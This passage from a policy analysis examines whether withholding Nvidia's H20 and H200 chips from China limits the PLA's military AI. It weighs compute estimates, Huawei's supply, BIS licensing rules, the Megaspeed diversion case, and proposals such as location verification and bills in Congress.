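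The two examples need very different numbers of chips. If the drones picked up 10,000 conversations at once, each at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to about 33,000 tokens per second. Ant Group's eight-H20 servers each process about 16,500 input tokens per second, so two servers, with 16 chips in total, could process all the transcripts. Turning speech into text and writing summaries would take more chips, but the total would still be in the dozens.

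Cyber operations could use far more chips. In Ant Group's larger test, each H20 served 48 requests at once, at about 15 tokens per second each. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need about 210 chips, and a million would need about 21,000. The real numbers would be higher because agents keep rereading long histories, which the H20 does slowly. Another thousand agents can always probe another network, whereas a third server adds little once two can read every conversation. If withholding inference chips directly limits any military use, that use is probably cyber operations.

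Matt Pottinger, who advised the White House on Asia in President Trump's first term, told Congress in January 2026 that H200 sales to China would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" in fields from nuclear weapons to drones and biological warfare (BusinessWorld, *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*). The nuclear claim makes more sense for the H200 than for the H20, which is badly suited to physics simulation.

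#### The Pentagon's own experience

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, argued in an NPR interview on 2 December 2026 that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*). He had explained his reasoning about three years earlier in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. His main example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to adopt AI faster. Maven's staff found that the department's existing computers were unsuited to AI, so they had to buy large numbers of GPUs. The project's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share of it went to computing.

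Allen wrote that the PLA began its own AI campaign at about the same time and had the same need. Researchers at CSET reviewed 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020. Every AI chip purchase among them specified American products.

Maven is good evidence because it shows how a military spent its own money. But it started with 2017 chips, so it shows that military AI needs accelerators, not that it needs the newest ones. The 2020 contracts are also old, and the PLA has since begun buying Chinese hardware as well.

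#### Weapons that use old chips

Most weapons do not need a chip as advanced as the H20. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, said in October 2023 that the PLA's weapons in service mostly used 45- and 28-nanometre chips and did not need A100s or H100s, according to the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*. Chip makers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres, and newer processes have smaller numbers. The 28-nanometre process dates from about 2011, and Nvidia's Hopper chips use one in the 4-nanometre class.

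Zhou had an interest in playing down the controls, but his claim is plausible because a missile's guidance computer does a narrow job and has to be reliable. He also accepted that the military needed supercomputers and large language models, but said that Chinese substitutes could provide them. His argument about weapons therefore does not refute the first premise as it applies to command posts and intelligence centres.

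Bresnick supports strict controls but nearly agrees with him about weapons. Because computer vision often doesn't need advanced chips, he accepts that returning to stricter controls would not threaten China's military AI ambitions "across the board".

### Can China get the same capacity elsewhere?

The main alternative supplier is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's best-known AI chips. Bresnick wrote in June 2026 that Huawei would reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips that year, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce. US rules keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China, so Chinese manufacturers have to make AI chips with older tools and an inefficient process.

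At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two versions and brought the training version forward by nine months, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). It also admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand. DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 Ascends alone equals about a fifth of the 750,000. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the 960 will go on sale in 2027, so it can't relieve the shortage before then.

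#### Market share and capacity

Figures for market share give a much rosier picture of China's chip industry:

- Chinese chip makers led by Huawei and Cambricon look set to gain a much larger share of China's AI server market, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*.
- Analysts suggest that domestic chips will supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.
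- Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, although the company acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)).

These claims can all be true while China is short of chips. If imports stopped completely, Chinese companies would have 100% of the market however few chips they made. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China came to only $2.4 billion in its latest reported quarter and have since stopped, so a Chinese company can outsell Nvidia there without selling many chips.

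A better test compares Chinese production with the imports Washington was willing to allow. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That implies domestic production of fewer than 500,000, well below Bresnick's 750,000 for Huawei alone. The estimates may differ because forecasts rose between February and June, or because many of Huawei's chips are not comparable to an H200. On either figure, the permitted imports would have outnumbered Huawei's newest chips.

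#### Is inference easier to replace?

Chinese officials seem to think that withholding the chips would weaken China's military. According to Bresnick, they have reportedly told the country's AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research and development. They have also told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers.

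The instruction about inference weakens the case for withholding the H20, because the H20 is best at inference. If Chinese chips can do the same work, refusing to sell H20s denies China less than refusing to sell H200s. But officials might have given the same instruction if Chinese chips were mediocre at inference and even worse at training. Goodrich said in 2025 that the H20 had more memory bandwidth than any Chinese chip then available.

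Total supply also matters, because a Chinese company can't use its Ascends for anything else while they are answering customers' questions. Huawei's admission concerned supply in general, not inference capacity, but a general shortage makes every imported inference chip more valuable. Chinese chips can also do some training, as the start-up Zhipu AI showed by releasing a model trained on them.

#### Nvidia's claim about the PLA

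Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has repeatedly argued that the Chinese military isn't interested in the company's products. An Nvidia spokesperson said in June 2026 that China had millions of domestic chips to spare. China may well have millions of chips, counting older models and every manufacturer, but it seems less likely that it has millions to spare, since Huawei can't meet its orders and Chinese internet companies are waiting for H200s held in Hong Kong.

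The claim that the PLA isn't interested in American chips conflicts with its own tenders. Bresnick notes that President Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency also told Congress the PLA was "aggressively" seeking them. Huang himself told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments* (PBS News, 2026) shows that several of his answers that day appeared to contradict his earlier statements, so his assurances about the PLA need support from other evidence.

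Nvidia could still be right that the PLA has enough domestic chips. A country that is a million chips short can still fully supply a military that gets priority and needs only a few thousand.

### How few chips the PLA would need

IFP estimates that Chinese internet companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025. The table compares that number with several measures of military demand. The first two rows are counts from public documents, and the rest are rough estimates.

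| | Chips | Share of 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three PLA tenders for H20s | 24 | 0.002% |
| Restricted chips that C4ADS found Chinese universities and institutes buying | 56 | 0.004% |
| One eight-chip server for each of WireScreen's 540 procurement records | 4,320 | 0.3% |
| Project Maven's yearly budget, if spent entirely on chips at $30,000 each | 8,300 | 0.6% |
| Ten times the estimate from WireScreen's records | 43,200 | 3.3% |

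The 4,320 figure could be too high or too low. Some of the records were for fewer than eight chips and others for more. The records also cover seven years and include government buyers outside the PLA. The last row allows for a large amount of secret purchasing.

If the United States banned the H20 and stopped 99% of those 1.3 million chips, the remaining 1% would be 13,000, three times the 4,320. For the ban alone to keep the PLA from getting 4,320 chips, it would have to stop more than 99.7%. Chinese companies would compete for the smuggled chips, but the PLA could afford to outbid them. At $30,000 each, 4,320 chips cost about $130 million, and China's official defence budget is above $200 billion a year.

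Even a perfect ban would come too late to deprive the PLA of H20s, because China already had about a million of them by early 2025. The PLA could also turn to Huawei, which would make 4,320 chips in about two days at a rate of 750,000 a year. Software written for Nvidia's chips would need changes, and Huawei's Ascend chips might be slower, but a buyer who needs only one server could order a second to make up the difference.

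Export controls make chips scarce, which mainly affects users who need a lot of them. It is therefore hard to keep a military from getting the few chips it needs for a small task. A unit that wants to translate intercepted messages needs only eight chips, and it will probably find them in any country that has hundreds of thousands.

Some military projects are large enough for scarcity to matter. The National University of Defense Technology's 474-node cluster would contain about 3,800 accelerators if each node had eight, although nobody has identified its processors. A force of a million cyber agents would need at least 21,000 H20s. The argument from scale would also fail if the PLA's secret demand were a hundred times the estimate from public records, because the PLA would then need about a third as many chips as the internet companies ordered. Nothing in the public records suggests that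 demand is that high, but secret demand would be unlikely to appear in them.

### Does civilian capacity reach the armed forces?

Chips sold to Chinese companies can help the PLA as hardware, when a company resells or rents them out, or through software, when the PLA adopts a model that a company has trained. Allen's argument for controlling sales to the whole country is mainly about hardware. According to CSIS, American companies had reliably obeyed the older rule against selling to military users, but resellers inside China got the chips to the military anyway.

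Using procurement records, The Wire China found that at least 23 of the just over 120 partners Nvidia lists in China had won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organisations on the US Entity List. The customers included five of the "Seven Sons" universities, subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors and a PLA unit. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, so they do not establish how many of its chips reached these customers.

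#### The effect on civilian models

Large numbers of chips matter for developing the software a military uses. A laboratory like DeepSeek or Alibaba's uses thousands of chips to develop a model and would use more if it could get them. Withholding hundreds of thousands of chips could slow such a laboratory even if the ban had no effect on a PLA unit with one server.

Withholding the chips would harm the PLA indirectly. With fewer chips, a Chinese AI laboratory would run fewer experiments and generate fewer attempts in reinforcement learning, so its next model would be later or weaker. The PLA would then adopt the model later or adopt a weaker one, and the systems it builds on the model would perform worse.

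The PLA adopts models quickly, so a delay in their release would soon affect it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle the next month. If a chip shortage had delayed R1 by six months, the vehicle would probably have been delayed by about as long or used a worse model.

However, a weaker model doesn't always make a military system much worse. It would hurt a cyber unit much more than a translation unit. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said the 2023 controls would affect "computing intensive" military work, such as training or deploying frontier models (South China Morning Post).

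Chinese laboratories and the PLA can also work around a chip shortage. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres outside China, though the US rule of November 2026 now restricts this. However much the controls slow Chinese laboratories, the PLA can still use the best open model from any country, including the United States.

If denial works mainly by slowing the development of civilian models, the most important chips to withhold are those that contribute most to that work. The H200 is good at every part of it. The H20 contributes mainly by generating attempts and synthetic data, and Chinese chips may be able to do some of that instead. The third premise is therefore a stronger reason to withhold the H200 than the H20, although much of the public argument about military inference has been about the H20.

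### Does the gain exceed the cost?

#### Would sales hold Huawei back?

David Sacks, who led the Trump administration's AI policy, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. In 2025, Huang called the ban on the H20 a "failure" that had only strengthened competitors like Huawei. Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, said in 2023 that bans would force Beijing to put more resources into its own chips, which would benefit its military and space programme. If they are right, withholding chips would weaken the PLA for a few years but strengthen it afterwards.

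Pottinger called Sacks's idea a "fantasy" (BusinessWorld), and Allen's history supports Pottinger. China announced more than $100 billion in semiconductor subsidies in 2014 and made replacing imported chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the United States restricted AI chips. Bresnick adds that Beijing knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so a temporary resumption of sales gives it no reason to stop investing. Tang and Tran saw no sign that the H200 decision had changed Beijing's plans, and thought the imports might temporarily meet demand while domestic production grew.

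Huawei's shortage is another problem for Sacks's argument, because a company that can't meet its orders doesn't lose a sale when a customer buys from Nvidia instead. Beijing also protects Huawei's market by requiring data centres to buy mostly Chinese chips, and it has reportedly made some import approvals conditional on purchases of domestic ones. Sales of American chips could start to hurt Huawei once it can make enough to meet demand, but Beijing could then tighten those rules.

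Sacks's argument is more persuasive for software. Goodrich pointed out that Chinese engineers have been learning to program Nvidia's chips since college. Every year without those chips gives them more reason to learn Huawei's tools. Nvidia told critics of the H20 sales that the chip would "help America win the support of developers worldwide". That benefit is real, but it is hard to weigh against a military risk, and Beijing can limit it by refusing the imports.

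#### Money and retaliation

Huang has described China as a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). The company's actual sales there have been much smaller. A full year at the rate of its $2.4 billion quarter would total $9.6 billion, less than a fifth of that sum. The government's 25% fee on that quarter's sales would be about $600 million.

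Beijing caused much of the shortfall by blocking purchases that Washington had allowed. An American ban on chips that Beijing would have rejected anyway costs the United States no revenue and gains it nothing. Both sides of the debate in Washington have tended to argue as if the United States alone decided whether the chips were sold.

Chinese retaliation for withholding chips could hurt the United States more than the lost sales. Bresnick writes that China's export controls on rare earths had "spooked" the Trump administration into a less confrontational policy on technology. Manufacturers use these metals in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles, so a dispute over chips could damage American weapons production. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Commerce Department was told in 2025 to avoid tough moves on China before a planned meeting between Trump and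 Xi Jinping. Bresnick criticises this approach as sacrificing long-term advantage for short-term stability, but the administration can't ignore the risk of retaliation while the country depends on Chinese rare earths.

#### Buying time

Bresnick claims only a modest benefit for export controls. He calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time" and accepts that smuggling will continue and that China will adapt. He wants the US military to use the time to protect its forces against AI-enabled surveillance and to adopt useful AI faster than the PLA does. The delay would be worth much less if the military did neither. Bresnick does not estimate how long it would last.

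The timing matters most for Taiwan, because US intelligence agencies believe that Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready for an operation against the island by 2027. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, said an earlier round of controls would not stop technologies already on track for that date. She thought they were probably aimed at capabilities that would be ready in 2035. By her reasoning, a ban now would do almost nothing to reduce the danger in the next year or two.

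Stockpiles further delay the effect of withholding chips. Andrei Chang, of the military magazine Kanwa Asian Defence, predicted in October 2023 that that month's export controls would not affect the PLA's equipment for two or three years, because China had already imported so many chips and chipmaking tools (South China Morning Post). That period has passed. The PLA and military-linked universities were still asking for restricted chips in 2025 and 2026, which could mean that they had begun to run short or that they expected suppliers to deliver.

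Goodrich blamed part of the delay on Washington, arguing that new controls leak months before they take effect and that Beijing uses those months to stockpile (TBPN Digest). A government would gain more time from export controls if it acted before announcing its intentions, but the H20 and H200 have each spent months in public dispute.

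## Can a sale be limited to civilian use?

US rules forbid companies from knowingly selling AI chips to the Chinese military without a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. But most of these rules depend on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. Once a chip is running in a Chinese data centre, anyone with an account there can use it, and the seller has no reliable way to find out who those users are.

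### What a seller has to know

US export rules, as quoted by IFP, define "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts or avoided learning them, and what one employee knows can make the whole company liable. A seller who notices a warning sign must ask about it. If the answer doesn't explain the sign, the seller must drop the sale, or report it to BIS and wait. A seller who asks and gets a false but convincing answer has probably complied with the law, even if the chips then go to the PLA.

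The main rule on military buyers is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It counts the armed services, the national police, most intelligence agencies, and anyone whose work is intended to support a military end use as military end users. A military end use means building a product into military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. The rule covers a PLA unit that wants a server to translate documents, because the unit belongs to the armed services. A private contractor doing the same translation for the PLA is harder to classify, because its work may not support any particular piece of equipment.

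The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of military end users but warns that it is incomplete, so sellers have to judge unlisted Chinese buyers for themselves. The military end-user rule applies only to a set list of products for China, while for Russia it applies to everything under US export jurisdiction. A separate BIS rule, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers any product under that jurisdiction if the seller knows it is meant for Chinese military intelligence.

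The Entity List is easier to follow. It names organisations that the US government has "reasonable cause to believe" are acting against American security or foreign policy interests (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2021). A seller only has to check the buyer's name against the list, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. But a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. About six weeks later, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

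### The supercomputer rule

The supercomputer rule applies to civilian as well as military buyers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a seller needs a licence if it knows a chip will go into a supercomputer in China. It covers even chips like the H20 that are below the ordinary performance limits.

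US regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. IFP credited each H20 with 74 trillion 32-bit operations per second:

200,000 ÷ 74 = about 2,700 H20s

IFP also estimated that this many chips would fill 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. That is well under half the volume limit, so a cluster of this size in an ordinary data centre would count as a supercomputer.

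The limit of 2,700 chips depends on which of the H20's 32-bit speeds one uses. IFP used the speed for TF32, a format designed for AI that calculates with only 19 of the 32 bits. The H20's speed with full 32-bit numbers is 44 trillion operations per second, which would raise the limit to about 4,500 chips. To stay within that limit, the 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 would have needed about 290 separate clusters instead of about 500. Even 290 is hard to believe, so IFP's argument about the orders still holds.

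The choice of measure matters more for smaller clusters. IFP thought the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 had probably broken the rule too. But Nvidia rates the H800 at 67 trillion full 32-bit operations per second, so by that measure the cluster would reach only 137 petaflops and be legal.

BIS can require a licence for a particular export even if the seller doesn't have this knowledge. It does so by sending the company a letter saying there is an "unacceptable risk" that the chips will end up in a supercomputer. IFP recommended such a letter for the H20, and the government intervened shortly afterwards.

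The rule is a poor way to prevent military use, though, because it only limits cluster size. In its tenders for H20s, the PLA sought servers with eight chips, which is 0.3% of IFP's limit. A large civilian laboratory is far more likely to exceed the limit.

### The conditions on H200 sales

The January 2026 rule requires much more from the seller. To have an application considered case by case, BIS requires the exporter to:

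- show that the total computing power of the H200s it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product
- show that the exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them
- have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment
- confirm that the chips are not for military use, and that no military or blacklisted party will get remote access to them
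- describe the buyer's physical security and how it checks its own customers
- list the remote users the buyer plans to serve who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are

Several of these conditions do not address who uses the chips. The laboratory checks that a chip is no faster than the exporter stated. The volume limit protects the American lead in total computing power, but it would let China buy far more chips than the PLA is known to have sought.

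The conditions on military use rest mainly on promises. The Chinese buyer describes its customers to Nvidia, and Nvidia passes the description on to BIS. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't require inspections in China, and Beijing would have to allow them. A list of remote users goes out of date quickly because cloud companies gain and lose customers every day.

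A Chinese company may be unable to answer honestly even if it wants to. The Chinese secrecy rules that Austin Wang described in Unitree's case would presumably also apply to a cloud company with a PLA customer.

#### The condition on trained models

One condition addresses the indirect route, in which the PLA adopts a model that a civilian company trained. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer the parameters of models trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also must not give a military user remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

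Read literally, this condition would stop Alibaba or Tencent from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, because anyone can download a published model. It would then limit the PLA's gain from the sales more than any other part of the rule, since Chinese military units have mostly adopted open models. But the rule doesn't mention open publication, so it isn't clear that BIS meant to forbid it. The condition would also be hard to enforce. A company that owns H200s, older Nvidia chips and Huawei chips could say it had trained a model on any of them, and the published parameters would not show which chips it had used.

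### Intermediaries, universities and subsidiaries

A chip may pass through a distributor, a server maker and a reseller before it reaches its user. American export rules apply to each transfer, including one between two companies inside China, but American investigators can't easily question a reseller in Shenzhen. The US government can add the reseller to the Entity List, which stops honest suppliers from dealing with it under that name.

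Universities are also difficult because a single university may have a hospital, a computer science course and a missile laboratory that can all use the same server. C4ADS found that universities stated only civilian purposes for the purchases it examined, and those purposes may well have been genuine at the time. The Entity List avoids this problem by restricting the whole institution, but Yang (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, that listed universities had obtained the chips.

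The law on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries has confused exporters. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to these subsidiaries in many countries. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved part of this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that scheme. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, but said that data centres already operating in good faith could keep using their chips for the time being.

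### Megaspeed

The best-known case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report this sequence of events:

- 2024: US officials notice "suspicious activity" and begin investigating whether chips have gone to restricted destinations.
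- February 2025: Singapore opens its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases.
- May 2025: US investigators ask Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- August 2025: Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, leaves the company.

US officials also inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang before the Justice Department took over the case as a criminal investigation.

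The affair became a public scandal in November 2026, when it emerged that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with her. On 1 December, House investigators questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to Mollman. Two days later, members of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee asked him about smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed and the relationship (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some of them accused him of lying about Nvidia's sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

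In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang called himself Nvidia's chief executive, although Kress had spoken as interim chief executive in November. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them. He also denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information.

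Huang's defence closely follows the legal test, because a seller without "knowledge" has not broken most of these rules. But a seller also has "knowledge" if it was aware of a high probability of diversion or avoided finding out. Under these rules, Nvidia's liability therefore depends mainly on what its staff knew before investigators asked for the sales records in May 2025, not just on what Huang believed, since an employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

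On 8 December, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reported that a federal indictment accused Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed* puts the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. At $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 83,000 chips, 19 times the 4,320 estimated from WireScreen's records, though the true number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges, which concern diversion to China, not specifically to the PLA. If they are right, one scheme could have supplied far more chips than all the known military requests combined.

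### How a civilian data centre can serve the military

A military can use a chip without owning or touching it. Suppose a Chinese internet company buys H200s under licence and installs them in the building named in its application. A software contractor rents eight of them, fine-tunes an open model overnight on a set of labelled pictures, and delivers the result to a PLA unit. The chips have not moved or changed owner, and the licence's record of them is still accurate, except perhaps for the list of users.

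Separating civilian and military users is even harder when a company runs a model as an online service. The server handles requests in batches, so a chip may be processing requests from a student and a military officer at the same time.

The data-centre operator can check who pays for an account, but a contractor with one military customer and twenty civilian ones looks like an ordinary business, and its fine-tuning jobs would look much the same for either kind of customer. Some military renting isn't secret, since the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed its agreement with Paratera directly.

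#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy, because US controls restricted the sale of hardware and renting computing time doesn't transfer hardware to the customer. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies.

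BIS announced a rule to close the gap on 15 November 2026. Its stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For the H200, that comes to:

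12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 chips

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres that work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting its chips between buildings. The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, though the law firm thinks some of BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements could be challenged.

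The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions. The licence requirement addresses smuggling and lets BIS examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave.

The limit of 12 million TPP is low enough to affect a Chinese company that trains large models abroad, but too high to stop a small military project. A server with eight H200s provides about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the limit, so a PLA contractor could rent one from a small foreign data centre without triggering the rule. The rule does not cover the H20 at all, because the chip's performance is just below the ordinary thresholds.

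### Resale of edge modules

Robot and drone modules are harder to control than data-centre chips. A distributor that sells ten thousand Nvidia Jetson modules to hobbyists, students and factories can't investigate every customer, and a buyer who wants twenty doesn't look unusual.

The military end-user rule can still apply if the seller knows where the modules are going. But a Chinese shop will rarely know this when an engineer buys them through a personal account. Resale has kept Russian factories supplied despite a ban, and in China the modules are sold legally.

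### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let an exporter check that a chip is still in the country it was sold to. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its own hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

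Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a signal has to go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it must be less than 900 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The actual limit is even shorter, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre.

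The method is hard to cheat because an owner can add delay but can't remove it. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. But a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip has moved, since the network may be busy. The owner can also disconnect the chip. IFP argues that this would itself be a warning sign, although some legitimate customers keep their servers offline for security. The method also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a different computer.

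IFP recommended location verification in 2025 as a measure the government could introduce immediately. The chips need no new hardware, and IFP cites a 2024 estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. BIS had already required location verification for one type of authorisation for foreign data centres, but that authorisation dated from the period of the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026. The January rule on H200 sales doesn't require location verification.

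Nvidia has developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate would help detect and prevent smuggling. He did not explain in his statement how it works. He also announced two new posts, chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Location verification could help catch a reseller that sends chips from Malaysia to China. It is far less useful for a chip that the United States has allowed a company to install in China, because the civilian buyer and the PLA are in the same country. The method uses a server that estimates a chip's distance by timing its replies. To distinguish a Tencent data centre from a military base 10 kilometres away, the server would have to detect a difference of about a tenth of a millisecond over fibre, and ordinary network delays can vary by more than that. The server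 would also have to be nearby, in China, and Beijing, which has already investigated the H20 for a possible backdoor, seems unlikely to welcome it.

Even a perfect location check would show only that the chip was in the right building, not what it was computing or who had asked for the answer. It also would not work for a Jetson in a drone, which doesn't need an internet connection and may fly only once.

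### Checking what a chip is doing

Other proposals would give the exporter more control over a chip after the sale. Each of them has a drawback when the aim is to prevent military use:

- **Operating licences.** The chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. This could disable a stolen or smuggled chip, but somebody would first have to find out that it was in the wrong hands.
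- **Limits on connections.** The chip would work only with a fixed group of others, so that buyers couldn't combine thousands of them into a training cluster. A military user with one server wouldn't notice.
- **Signed records of use.** The chip would keep a record of the programs it ran, which an inspector could check later. This could show that a company had carried out a large training run, or had used more chips than it declared. It would not reliably show the purpose of a small one, because the same program can fine-tune a model on pictures of cargo ships or warships.

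These ideas are less ready than location verification. Many modern chips can already check that their own software is genuine. But the buyer has the chip for years and can attack the protection with laboratory equipment, so designers would have to make it much more resistant to tampering. A remote off switch would also give Beijing a good reason to refuse the chips and other foreign customers a reason to worry.

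Inspections might reveal more about the users than any of these devices. IFP suggested visits at random intervals and a full account of each company's chips, and inspectors could also ask to see customer contracts. BIS set a precedent by requiring foreign data centres to accept inspections under the same authorisation that called for location verification. In China, however, inspectors would need the cooperation of a government that wants its military to have the technology.

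### Bills in Congress

By early 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills on chip location, remote access and the approval of sales. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips and require exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend the law behind US export controls to cover remote access, so that BIS could directly regulate the rental of computing power. The November rule instead restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out. If the bill became law, BIS could in principle forbid a Chinese military contractor to rent even one server, but the operator would still have to recognise that the customer was a military contractor.

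Also in January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. But Congress would have to rely on the same assurances from the buyer that BIS receives now.
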